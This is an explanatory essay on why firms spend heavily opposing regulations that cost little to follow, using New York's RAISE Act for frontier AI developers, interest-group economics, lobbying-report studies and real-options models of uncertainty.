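# Why firms oppose regulations that cost little to follow, and what this explains about frontier AI developers

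## What a cheap rule is and why opposition to one needs explaining

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) is a state law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It mostly requires documents. A developer has to publish a framework that explains how it manages severe risks, put out transparency reports, and disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. When its sponsor, the state assemblyman Alex Bores, ran for Congress the next year, a super PAC whose funders include the president of OpenAI spent more than $8 million to defeat him, by the count in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, while groups on the other side spent over $19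 million for him. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.)

Spending on that scale looks out of proportion to a duty to publish documents, but the pattern is older than AI. Legal Planet's *Why Does Industry Always Attack New Rules?*, a post on an environmental-law blog, describes the same pattern in challenges to rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Companies challenge a new EPA rule in court almost at once, and the rule often survives after they have spent millions on lawyers. Some of these challenges make sense, because the rule is very expensive and the companies have a good chance of winning. It is harder to explain why firms also fight rules they could tolerate.

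### Direct and indirect cost

Direct compliance cost is what a firm spends on staff, lawyers, audits, testing and equipment to follow a rule. Indirect cost is any other loss the firm expects from the rule, such as lost freedom of action, lawsuits, stigma or stricter rules later. A cheap rule is one with a low direct cost, whatever its indirect cost.

Under the RAISE Act, the salary of the person who writes the framework is a direct cost. If the framework commits the company to an extra month of tests and a rival launches first, the testers' pay is a direct cost and the lost sales are an indirect one. Fines are also indirect costs, since a firm pays them for failing to do what the rule requires. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives them as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An indirect cost to the firm need not be a loss to anyone else.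 If a rule leads a company to hold back a dangerous model, it has worked as its drafters intended, even though the company loses revenue.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply with the RAISE Act in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These figures are rough, because he got them by asking chatbots to read the bill, and the draft they read still required third-party audits. But he was arguing against the bill and had no obvious reason to understate the hours.

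Multiplying the hours by an hourly wage gives the cost in money. Rinehart's earlier *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) mentions $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage that economists used to estimate the cost of a set of California privacy rules. At that rate, the first year would cost between about $108,000 and $283,000, and ten years at the top of his range of hours would cost about $1.7 million. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate in the same article, the ten years would cost about $6.8 million. These estimates exclude the computing power that tests use.

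A first-year bill of $283,000 can be judged against a developer's revenue or the cost of training one model. According to Morrison Foerster, the heavier duties in the amended RAISE Act fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the bill is under 0.06 percent of revenue even for the smallest of them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates a training cost of around $100 million for a model that takes 10^26 computing operations, the size at which the New York and California laws begin to apply. The bill is just under 0.3 percent of that cost.

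The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) made a similar estimate for a heavier set of duties, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. It assumed five extra staff for three months of internal testing, about €100,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was roughly €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations. For a model a hundred times larger, the compliance cost rose only to about €1.4 million, while investment in the model rose from €61 million to nearly €2 billion, so compliance fell from 1.34 percent of the investment to 0.07 percent.

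The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its staffing assumptions were fairly generous to the companies, but its estimate of GPT-4's cost was not. It put that cost at €457 million by counting the full purchase price of the chips, which a company can use again. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a figure of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, from the research group Epoch AI. Compliance would take between 2 and 3 percent of that figure, roughly ten times the share that The Future Society reported. That is still a small share, and training runs have since become much more expensive. The same work quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier models trained in 2024 would cost on the order of $1 billion.

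### When opposition pays

A rule's cost as a share of revenue shows whether a firm can afford it, but not whether the rule is worth fighting. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice a $2 million expense, yet it might still sign a trade association's letter against the rule, because signing costs almost nothing. Opposition to a cheap rule needs special explanation only when the opposition itself is expensive.

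Three quantities matter. Let Δp be the fall in the rule's chance of passing that the firm's opposition brings about, L the firm's total net loss if the rule passes, and C the cost of opposing. Opposing pays when

Δp × L > C

L is the direct cost plus the indirect cost, minus anything the firm gains from the rule, so it can be negative. Legal Planet mentions that industry welcomed an EPA fuel-efficiency standard for heavy trucks, which saved far more on fuel than it added to the price of the trucks.

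Suppose a rule has a direct cost of $2 million, which would cover a little more than ten years of RAISE compliance at the top of Rinehart's range and a lawyer's wage. Its indirect cost is $100 million, a number chosen for illustration. Suppose the firm can spend $5 million to lower the rule's chance of passing by 10 points, say from 60 to 50 percent.

- Counting only the direct cost, the campaign is worth 0.10 × $2 million = $0.2 million. The firm would throw away $4.8 million.
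- Counting both, it is worth 0.10 × $102 million = $10.2 million. The firm comes out $5.2 million ahead.

If the firm stood to lose only the $2 million direct cost, a $5 million campaign would lose money even if it were certain to defeat the rule. If the campaign lowers the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, it justifies $5 million only if the total loss exceeds $50 million, so the indirect cost must be above $48 million. If the total loss is $102 million, a reduction of just under 5 points is enough.

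Firms can also pool their money. Ten firms that each face $2 million in direct cost have $20 million at stake together, so a 10-point fall in the bill's chance of passing is worth $2 million to them. That is still less than the $5 million cost of the campaign, and some firms may not pay their share. If a firm aims to weaken a bill rather than kill it, the same reasoning applies to the difference between the loss it expects with and without its campaign.

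The "rule" in the condition may also be different from the one in the headlines. The governor signed the act in December 2025, so an election in June 2026 could not undo it. If the spending against Bores made financial sense, it must have been because it affected other bills' chances of passing, and Transformer did interpret it as a warning to other candidates.

Nobody can observe Δp, because a legislature votes on a given bill once and we can't see how it would have voted if the firm had stayed quiet. The condition is therefore a poor tool for estimating what a firm fears, but it is better at ruling out explanations. If a firm spends several times its whole direct cost on opposing a rule, that cost cannot be the reason, unless the estimate of it is badly wrong.

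### The explanations on offer

Either something other than direct cost makes L large, or the people who choose to fight are not weighing the firm's losses at all. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have proposed versions of both:

- A rule takes away discretion, a firm's freedom to change its plans or practices without breaking a rule or asking permission.
- Uncertainty makes early commitment expensive, because being able to decide later, when the firm knows more, has a worth of its own, which economists call option value.
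- A first rule can have a precedent effect, a change in the chance of later, costlier rules, and a regulator may also tighten a requirement once firms show they can meet it cheaply (the ratchet effect).
- New duties create liability, whether through lawsuits that draw on a firm's own published plans or through pre-harm enforcement, which means penalties for breaking a safety duty even when no damage has occurred.
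- Public disclosure can damage a firm's reputation with customers, investors and recruits.
- Companies in one industry face different costs, so a few that a rule hits hard may carry on a fight that the others would not have started.
- Executives and trade associations can earn credit for fighting a rule even when the fight does nothing for the shareholders or member companies who pay for it.

These explanations overlap a good deal in practice, and a single clause can fit at least three of them. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. A developer could dislike that office because it may later restrict how the company works, because nobody yet knows what it will require, or because its rulemaking power makes further rules easier to write.

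### Two rival readings

Perhaps there is no puzzle, because the direct cost is larger than it looks. Official estimates of paperwork are unreliable. The US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a proposed reporting rule for frontier AI would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, and three trade groups replied that this was far too low. Rinehart had chatbots redo the estimate and got between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He also cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which found that one agency had understated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overstated one by more than 12 million hours.

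Vague drafting makes a rule more expensive to follow, because lawyers have to guess what will satisfy the regulator. Companies complained about this, and so did Governor Hochul, who wrote when she signed the RAISE Act that the text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature amended the act the following spring.

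The hidden-cost explanation is worth considering, but it requires the stated cost to be far too low. The highest chatbot figure for the federal rule was a little over three times the official one. In the worked example, the direct cost would have to be 25 times its stated value before it alone justified the $5 million. Anyone who explains the opposition this way would have to show an error of that size for the rule in question.

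The other reading is that firms sincerely think the rule is bad policy. People who would bear no compliance costs have made serious arguments against these laws. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that the danger in chemical or biological weapons lies in access to the precursor materials and not in the AI model. He also asked why a developer that had passed an independent audit should have to meet a separate "reasonableness" standard. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* describes how the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica both objected in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of the most expensive models. Neither is a perfectly disinterested critic, since Li once worked for Google and Stoica co-founded the AI company Databricks, though Geoffrey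 Hinton, who supported the bill, had worked for Google too.

If the objection is sincere, the condition for opposing is not much help in predicting what a company will do. A company that believes a law will harm the country may spend more fighting it than the law would ever cost the company. But beliefs and interests usually match here, and people find it easy to believe what suits them. An executive's signature on a letter opposing the law may therefore not show whether the objection is sincere or calculated.

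### Why the stated reason does not settle it

Companies choose arguments to suit their audience. A Legal Planet post claims that firms "not uncommonly" tell courts and regulators that a rule would be catastrophic while telling investors that it will not be a problem. The post relies on lawyers' experience and doesn't count how often this happens, so it shows only that a company's stated reason can depend on who is listening. Still, a company worried mostly about lawsuits has an obvious incentive to tell legislators that a rule will hurt small companies, since that is more persuasive than saying the rule will make the company easier to sue.

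The fight over SB 1047 followed this pattern. Opponents stressed compliance costs and harm to startups and open-source software. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that the companies were really worried about liability. He may have been right, but he was their adversary and was guessing at their motives, so neither his account nor theirs settles why they opposed the bill.

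Often the stated reason fits several explanations equally well. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the super PAC that opposed Bores says it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. It could say this because it prefers one national standard to fifty state ones, or because it expects Congress to pass something weaker or nothing at all. Even if the argument serves the group's interests, it can still be correct.

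Firms' actions are more informative, because the explanations predict different behaviour. A firm that minds the paperwork should soften when lawmakers cut the paperwork. A firm worried about liability should be won over by a safe harbour (a clause that protects a firm from liability if it has met stated conditions), even if the reporting duties stay. A firm that fears the precedent should keep fighting even when the direct cost is almost zero. A firm that sincerely thinks the policy is bad should object just as loudly when the burden falls only on its competitors.

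## Interest-group theory and what lobbying reports show

All of those predictions assume that a firm dislikes the rule. Much of the economics of regulation assumes instead that an industry usually wants regulation and gets it. The classic statement of this view is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). His theory makes a campaign against a rule that costs little to follow look even stranger.

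### Regulation as something industries buy

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as a product with a supply and a demand. Politicians supply it in return for the votes and money they need. According to ProMarket (2021), an industry can lobby them, finance their campaigns and give them jobs after they leave office. The state can pay an industry back in cash, but Stigler thought most industries would rather control who may enter their market. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, except that every newcomer to refining would have claimed a share of it.

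An industry can also use rules against a competing industry. In the early 1930s, trucks were taking freight from the railroads, and states were setting weight limits for trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railroads mostly hauled freight long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

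Stigler's best-known claim was that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". He knew of rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he called them exceptional. His claim was too strong, and a ProMarket retrospective fifty years later put overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* describes a case the theory could not explain. Some rules made electric utilities charge a customer 500 miles from the grid the same rate as one next door to it, and it is hard to see what the utilities gained.

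Sam Peltzman, also an economist at Chicago, offered a more general theory in 1976, in which a politician balances producers against consumers. Suppose the politician sets a price p. A higher price loses support among consumers, while a higher industry profit π(p) wins support among producers. If S is total political support, the politician does best where

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂π) × π′(p) = 0

The first term is negative because consumers dislike high prices. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so π′(p) is zero there and the whole sum is negative. A small price cut from that level pleases consumers and costs the industry almost nothing, so even a politician who is very friendly to the industry will set the price below the monopoly level.

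By the same reasoning, a politician gains from passing a safety rule that voters like and that costs the industry little, whether or not the industry asked for it. Peltzman's version can therefore explain why legislatures pass low-cost rules that firms dislike, but not why the firms would spend much to stop them.

### Who pays for the fight

When an industry defeats a rule, every firm in it benefits, including those that paid nothing towards the campaign, so each firm would like the others to pay. Mancur Olson built a theory of interest groups on this free-riding problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organise more readily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Dickinson (2026) uses Olson's theory in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue that large technology companies will out-organise the voting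 public and shape the laws meant to restrain them.

Suppose defeating a rule is worth $50 million to an industry in total, and a campaign against it costs $5 million. Assume also that the firms are the same size, that a fully funded campaign is certain to win, and that its chance of winning falls in proportion to any shortfall.

| | 5 firms | 500 firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each firm's stake | $10 million | $100,000 |
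| Equal share of the campaign | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Net result for a firm that pays for all of it | gain of $5 million | loss of $4.9 million |
| Drop in the chance of winning if one firm withholds its share | 20 points | 0.2 points |
| Expected loss to that firm | $2 million | $200 |

A firm in the small industry would save $1 million by not contributing but lose $2 million in expected benefit, so it contributes. A firm in the large industry would save $10,000 and lose only $200, so it doesn't, even though all 500 firms would be better off if everyone contributed. On these assumptions, contributing makes sense only if the industry has fewer than ten firms, ten being the value of winning divided by the cost of the campaign.

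Frontier developers gain little by defeating a rule that is cheap to follow, so they may struggle to organise against it even though there are only a handful of them. Suppose five developers each face the $1.7 million worked out earlier for ten years of RAISE Act compliance. Together they have $8.5 million at stake, so a $5 million campaign that was sure to win would pay for the group. But each dollar that any one developer spent would buy only about 34 cents' worth of protection for itself.

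Firms rarely have equal stakes, which changes the result. If one of the 500 firms stood to lose $10 million of the $50 million, it would gain by paying for the whole campaign alone. A standing trade association also changes the result. Its members pay dues for many reasons, and once it has a staff and a mailing list, adding one more bill to its agenda costs very little.

### What the theories predict for a cheap rule

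The first prediction is that firms will only weakly oppose rules that cost little to follow. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) derives this from a model in which an industry lobbies an agency. The closer the proposed rule comes to what the industry wants, the less the industry lobbies. But a lack of lobbying can also reflect the industry's influence. If resisting lobbyists is hard for the agency and lobbying is easy for the industry, the threat of lobbying is enough to get the industry the rule it prefers. Some rules may therefore cost little to follow because the regulator expected firms to fight stricter ones.

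The second prediction is that large firms will support some rules that cost them money. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, and it depends on the rule having a fixed cost that is about as high for a small firm as for a large one. Suppose a rule costs every firm in a market $1 million and drives out small firms with combined sales of $50 million. If the largest firm picks up $20 million of those sales and keeps a fifth as profit, it gains $4 million a year for a cost of $1 million. Its loss L in the condition for opposing is then negative, and it should lobby for the rule.

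The economists Macedoni and Weinberger give the tobacco law of 2009 as an example of this strategy. The law imposed testing and reporting requirements and advertising restrictions on every American cigarette company. Philip Morris, the largest, supported it, while the smaller R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman has seen similar effects in drug approval, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators can, and in the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to exit.

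Some economists thought AI companies might support regulation of their own industry, as Philip Morris had. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that they might lobby for safety standards to keep new competitors out, and noted that the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had recently asked for more regulation.

The RAISE Act gives large AI developers little reason to support it. A startup below the law's $500 million revenue threshold pays almost nothing, so the law cannot drive it out of the market, and compliance costs too little to bankrupt any company above the threshold. Exemptions like this one are common in politics. Stigler noticed that oil import quotas let the smallest refiners import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent, and he thought small firms generally have more influence in politics than in the market. But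 an exemption that wins over small firms also removes large firms' best reason to support the rule. When a rule costs little to follow and exempts small firms, interest-group theory predicts that large firms will be nearly indifferent, perhaps with some minor complaints.

### Twenty thousand lobbying reports

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) is the most direct test of the second prediction. It starts from a standard trade model, in which firms differ in productivity and the least productive ones close when costs rise, and adds a government that sets product rules and gives extra weight to the profits of large or small firms. In the model, a rule that raises fixed costs closes small firms and can leave the large survivors better off. A rule that raises only the cost of each unit, as a cigarette tax does, doesn't change which firms survive, so even the largest firms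 gain nothing from it.

To see which side firms take, Macedoni and Weinberger used the reports that US federal law requires from lobbyists. A report lists the client and the sum spent, and describes the issues in free text, but it has no box for the client's position. Searching for the words "support" and "oppose" doesn't work well. One company's report used the word "support", for example, but for a resolution against a greenhouse-gas finding by the EPA. So they sorted a sample by hand and trained a program on it to sort the rest. They counted a firm as supporting regulation if it wanted stricter rules or opposed weakening existing ones, as opposing if it wanted the reverse, and as "Not Known" if the text left its position unclear.

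Macedoni and Weinberger write in their summary of the results that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The link was stronger in concentrated industries, where the loss of a competitor is worth more to the remaining firms, and in industries where compliance is mostly a fixed cost. They also tested whether large firms support rules to shape them, to advertise their own quality or to improve their reputation, but none of these explanations accounted for the effect of size.

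By contrast, among firms of similar size, those with a lot of physical equipment and debt tended to oppose regulation, especially if they could not easily put the equipment to other uses. This matters when applying the 12-point figure to a real company, because large firms usually have more capital as well as more sales. Capital is probably a poor explanation for opposition to the RAISE Act, however, because publishing a safety framework does not require a developer to rebuild a data centre. A rule that held back a finished model could still leave expensive chips earning less.

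The reliability of the 12 points depends on the coding, and an earlier draft that Macedoni and Weinberger released in September 2024 gives some reasons for caution. They started with 127,850 reports from listed companies and sorted 3,086 by hand. They found that 1,434 supported stricter rules, 387 opposed them and 1,265 were unclear, so about 79 percent of the reports with a clear position were supportive. One version of the program, run on the full set, found 33,203 supporting reports and 1,086 opposing ones, or 97 percent support by the same measure.

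Part of that gap may come from the hand-sorted sample, which covered only certain topics and only reports with explicit language. The program may also have been bad at recognising opposition. The better of the draft's two versions was 86 percent accurate, but only one in eight hand-sorted reports expressed opposition, so a program could reach that accuracy while missing nearly all the opposed reports. Macedoni and Weinberger say they checked a separate sample by hand for the later study and found no systematic bias, which is some reassurance.

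The estimated effect of firm size in the draft was also tiny. In the main comparison, a firm with ten times the sales of another was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. This figure can't be compared directly with the later study's headline figure, which comes from a different set of reports and holds capital constant. The effect had the same direction in both studies, so its direction is more reliable than its estimated size.

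### What lobbying text leaves out

Nearly three quarters of the lobbying reports in the draft had no clear position. A company has to disclose that it lobbied on a bill, but it can list just the bill's number. If the bill is popular, opponents have more reason than supporters to leave out their position. Macedoni and Weinberger checked whether firms with a known position were unusually large and found that they tended to be somewhat smaller, but this doesn't show whether opponents keep quiet more often than supporters do. The draft mentions that ExxonMobil wanted stricter rules in every report where its position was clear, but that probably isn't true of all its lobbying.

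The coding also blurs differences that matter for rules that cost little to follow. A firm that backs a weak bill to prevent a stronger one counts as a supporter. The draft leaves out any firm that lobbied both for and against stricter rules on one topic in the same year, which could exclude a company that endorsed a law in general but fought its details. The topics include intellectual property and protection against imports, and a company that lobbies for stronger patents is seeking a benefit. None of the variables measures what a particular rule would cost, so nobody can examine the low-cost rules separately.

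The data also miss much of the lobbying on frontier AI bills, because they cover only federal lobbying by listed companies. A privately held developer that fought a state bill would not appear, and neither would a trade association. Firms may be relying on associations less. *Why firms lobby more alone than collectively*, a survey of large companies in Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, starts from the observation that in many countries firms increasingly lobby alone. But a company that would rather not attach its name to an unpopular position has an obvious reason to lobby through an association. The lobbying reports are therefore decent evidence that large firms sometimes want stricter rules, but much weaker evidence that they seldom fight rules that cost little to follow.

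### Why someone might fight anyway

If a rule costs the average firm very little, an unusual firm or the people running the campaign against the rule may be driving the opposition. Legal Planet offers explanations of both kinds.

The first is that costs differ between firms, so a few may sue over a rule that the rest hardly mind. The opponent may also be outside the regulated industry. By 2016 the electric utilities had generally accepted an EPA rule on mercury, while the coal industry, which sells them fuel, had not. In an association, members that hardly care about a rule will let a member that cares a great deal have its way, and the public then hears that "the industry" opposes the rule. This fits Olson's theory well, since it is the case of the one firm with $10 million at stake.

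The second explanation is a conflict of interest between executives and shareholders. An executive may get credit for standing up to regulators, while the legal bills go unnoticed in a large budget. Executives also face pressure to conform, because if competitors are fighting the rule, poorly informed shareholders may ask why their own company isn't.

The credit doesn't need to be large. In the earlier example, a campaign that saved only direct costs lost the company $4.8 million. An executive who owns 0.1 percent of the company bears $4,800 of that loss. If a reputation as a fighter is worth more than $4,800 to the executive's career, the executive gains by approving the campaign even though it loses money for almost everyone else.

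Trade associations similarly have to show members that their dues buy something, and a lawsuit is easier to show than a quiet compromise. Legal Planet adds that groups like the US Chamber of Commerce may want a reputation for aggression that does not serve most of their members' interests.

An association that attacks a harmless rule may be wasting its members' money or investing it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. In the model in *Delegation and Lobbying*, the threat of lobbying can by itself persuade an agency to write milder rules. If this also happens in practice, a reputation for fighting every rule is worth money to the members, who lose a little fighting each cheap rule but save more on the expensive rules that regulators never propose.

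### Telling these apart from a real loss

Legal Planet's explanations are plausible but hard to check, because the post reports no data on executives' careers or associations' budgets, and almost any campaign can be attributed to bad faith. The explanations are useful only if they predict something we would not also expect from firms whose shareholders really stood to lose money.

Economists can test whether a rule would cost shareholders money with an event study, which infers the value of news from unusual share price movements. If the rule would cost them money, the share price should fall when the rule becomes more likely to pass. If only the executives gain from fighting the rule, the price should hardly move.

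A company's statements to its investors are also evidence of how a rule affects it. *Measuring Regulatory Barriers Using Annual Reports of Firms* (2023) argues that the annual reports of US listed companies are truthful about regulation because shareholders read them. When China required truck makers to fit a new kind of throttle in 2005, the American parts maker Williams Controls described the rule as an opportunity. The argument is stronger for good news than for bad, since companies also list remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. A warning about a rule in an annual report therefore proves little. It is more informative when a company tells a legislature that a rule would be ruinous but never mentions it to shareholders, which suggests that the loss is small.

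Executives who own much of the company pay for much of a wasteful campaign themselves. If opposition to regulation comes from a conflict of interest with shareholders, these executives should oppose it less than hired managers with few shares do. That conflict also can't explain why an executive would give personal money to a super PAC, as OpenAI's president did, because shareholders don't pay for the gift. Personal conviction or a large stake in the company could explain it.

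It helps to compare an association's position with those of its members. If an association opposes a rule that its largest members endorse or say nothing about, either a minority of members with high costs or the association's staff are driving the opposition. Exempting the members with high costs would help show which. Those members should then lose interest, so an association that was speaking for them should stop opposing the rule, while one that needed the fight for its own reputation would look for another objection. If several members lobby against the rule under their own names, and keep paying to do so after the exemption, they probably expect to lose something themselves.

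## Models of uncertainty and lost discretion

A company may know exactly what a rule's paperwork will cost but not how the rule will affect its business, because legislators often leave important terms for a regulator or a court to define. Economists use the theory of real options to analyse how firms decide under this kind of uncertainty. The theory treats the chance to invest later like a financial option, which gives an investor the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price.

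### The value of waiting

Ben Bernanke worked out the basic argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a 1980 working paper that became a journal article in 1983. He assumed that a firm cannot undo an investment, and that by waiting it will learn something about how the investment would turn out. A machine tool is an example of an irreversible investment, because once it is finished, nobody can turn it into something very different without a large loss. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that most investment spending fits these assumptions, since firms can rarely get their money back but can often delay.

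Suppose a project costs $100 million and a new rule that affects it is vague. The project will be worth $180 million if the regulator reads the rule leniently and $60 million if the regulator reads it strictly. Both readings are equally likely, and the firm will learn which one applies in a year. We ignore interest for simplicity.

- If the firm invests now, it makes 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = $20 million on average, plus the first year's profit.
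- If it waits, it invests only after a lenient reading and makes 0.5 × (180 − 100) = $40 million on average.

So the firm should wait unless the first year's profit is more than $20 million. Under the conventional rule, the firm would go ahead because the average value of $120 million exceeds the cost of $100 million. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, citing Dixit and Pindyck (1994), notes that when a firm can delay a project, this rule is suitable only if the firm could also undo the project.

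The $20 million difference is the expected cost of a mistake. Half the time, a firm that invests early will have paid $100 million for something worth $60 million, which is a mistake of $40 million. In Bernanke's general version, a firm should invest now only if

cost of delay > probability that investing now proves a mistake × expected size of the mistake

Bernanke showed that this applies equally to a firm that likes taking risks, because the value of waiting comes from the information it brings. In a paper on antitrust, Pindyck treated the lost option to wait as a cost of investing that matters as much as the price of a machine or a factory.

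### The bad news principle

If the project were worth $220 million under a lenient reading instead of $180 million, investing now would make 0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = $40 million on average, plus the first year's profit, and waiting would make 0.5 × (220 − 100) = $60 million. Both figures are $20 million higher than before, so the gap between them is still $20 million. But if the project's value under the strict reading fell from $60 million to $40 million, the gap would grow to $30 million.

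The algebra shows why. Let K be the project's cost, H its value under a lenient reading, S its value under a strict one, q the chance of a strict reading and π the first year's profit. Then

value of waiting − value of investing now = (1 − q)(H − K) − [(1 − q)H + qS − K + π] = q(K − S) − π

H, the value of the good outcome, cancels out because after a lenient reading the firm ends up with the project whether or not it waited. Raising H therefore gives the firm no reason to hurry, and only the bad outcome affects the timing. Economists call this the "bad news principle", and Yishay Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, credits it to Bernanke's 1983 article.

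A government that wants firms to invest under a new rule will therefore achieve little by making the lenient reading more generous. It would do better to rule out the harshest readings early. Pindyck similarly stressed the importance of stable, credible policy.

Uncertainty can also stop a firm from choosing between two good projects. Bernanke's example was a country that imports energy from exporters who have just formed a cartel. Firms there can build energy-saving or energy-intensive equipment. Either may look better than holding on to the money, but a firm that doesn't know how long the cartel will last may build neither. An AI developer could face the same problem if it didn't know whether a rule would require a large in-house testing team or outside auditors.

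### Delay and opposition

All of this concerns when a firm should invest. Whether it should pay to defeat the rule is a separate question, and to answer it we need to know how the firm would have done without the rule.

Suppose that without the rule the project would certainly be worth $120 million, and that the first year's profit is $5 million. The firm would invest at once and make $25 million. The vague rule leaves the average value at $120 million, but the firm can now wait and make $40 million on average. The firm is better off with the rule and has no reason to oppose it, though its customers may have to wait another year for the product.

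This result is a little artificial, because few rules make a project much more valuable when regulators read them leniently. More often, a lenient reading at best leaves the project's value unchanged. Suppose a second vague rule leaves that value at $120 million under a lenient reading and cuts it to $60 million under a strict one, so the average falls to $90 million. The table gives the best average result, in millions of dollars, for three firms in different positions.

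| | No rule | Project worth 180 or 60 | Project worth 120 or 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm can wait a year | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Firm loses the market to a rival if it waits | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Firm has already spent the $100 million | 125 | 125 | 95 |

The last row doesn't subtract the $100 million, because the firm can't get it back whatever it does. (In the last column, the firm in the race would lose $5 million on average if it invested, so it gives up the project.)

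Uncertainty that leaves the average unchanged does not hurt any of these firms on average. The rule that lowers the average costs a firm $15 million if it can wait, $25 million if it is in a race and $30 million if it has already spent the money. The last two firms lose more because they cannot avoid the strict reading by waiting to see whether it comes.

Frontier developers are often in both of those positions, with expensive chips already in place and competitors close behind, so they have more reason than most companies to oppose a rule that might turn out to be strict. A company with large debts might not survive a strict reading of the rule, so it could dislike uncertainty even when the average outcome stays the same. But if the rule covers rivals too, they have the same reason to hesitate, and a company that waits is less likely to fall behind.

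The uncertainty also has to end soon, or it won't even cause delay. Bernanke pointed out that a firm gains nothing by waiting for news that isn't coming. If courts will need ten years to settle an unclear legal standard, a firm that waits one year will know little more than before.

A new regulator's first decisions are probably the most informative. Bernanke illustrated this with an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles represents the firm's estimate of its chances and each piece of news adds one marble. Adding a white marble raises the estimate from 50 percent to 67 percent if the urn holds one of each colour, but only to 50.5 percent if it holds fifty of each. Waiting is therefore most attractive just after a legislature has passed a new kind of law, and becomes less attractive once the regulator has a record.

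### When a rule makes things clearer

A law can also end existing uncertainty. Suppose no legislature has acted yet, and the firm expects its project to be worth either $180 million or $60 million, depending on what eventually passes. If a clear law settled the question today, the firm would invest at once if the project were worth $180 million, making $85 million including the first year's profit, and would otherwise not invest. Its average gain would be $42.5 million.

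For a firm that can wait a year, early clarity is worth only $2.5 million, because it would have made $40 million anyway. But a firm in a race would otherwise have to commit without knowing the answer and make $25 million on average, so early clarity is worth $17.5 million to it. The companies under the most competitive pressure should be the keenest on a clear rule, even before they know whether it will be a good one for them. (One national rule could appeal to firms facing several different state laws for the same reason.)

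This suggests a way to check complaints about vagueness. If a company objects to a bill because it is vague, we should expect it to ask for definitions and stop opposing the bill once it gets them. If it keeps opposing a clearly written bill, it was probably worried more about the cost of complying with a strict reading than about uncertainty.

### Discretion as an option

A firm's freedom to change its plans is an option too, and a rule can take it away at almost no direct cost. Suppose a law requires a developer to publish a safety plan and then follow it. The plan costs $1 million to write. There is a 10 percent chance that the developer will later want to depart from the plan and would gain $300 million by doing so, perhaps because a rival has released a better model and the plan requires two more months of tests. The duty to follow the plan then has an expected cost of 0.10 × $300 million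 = $30 million, thirty times the cost of writing it.

Under the condition for opposing, a campaign that lowers the law's chance of passing by 10 points is now worth $3.1 million to this one company, compared with $0.1 million if we count only the direct cost. That is still less than the $5 million the campaign costs in the earlier example. To justify that spending, the chance of wanting to depart would have to be a little over 16 percent, or several developers would have to split the cost.

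The $30 million figure may be too high, because it assumes that the developer will obey the law however much that costs. If it could break its plan, pay the RAISE Act's top fine of $1 million for a first violation and face no other consequences, the duty would cost at most 10 percent of that, or $100,000. So lost discretion can explain much opposition only if companies treat breaking the law as out of the question or expect consequences well beyond the fine, such as lawsuits or bad publicity.

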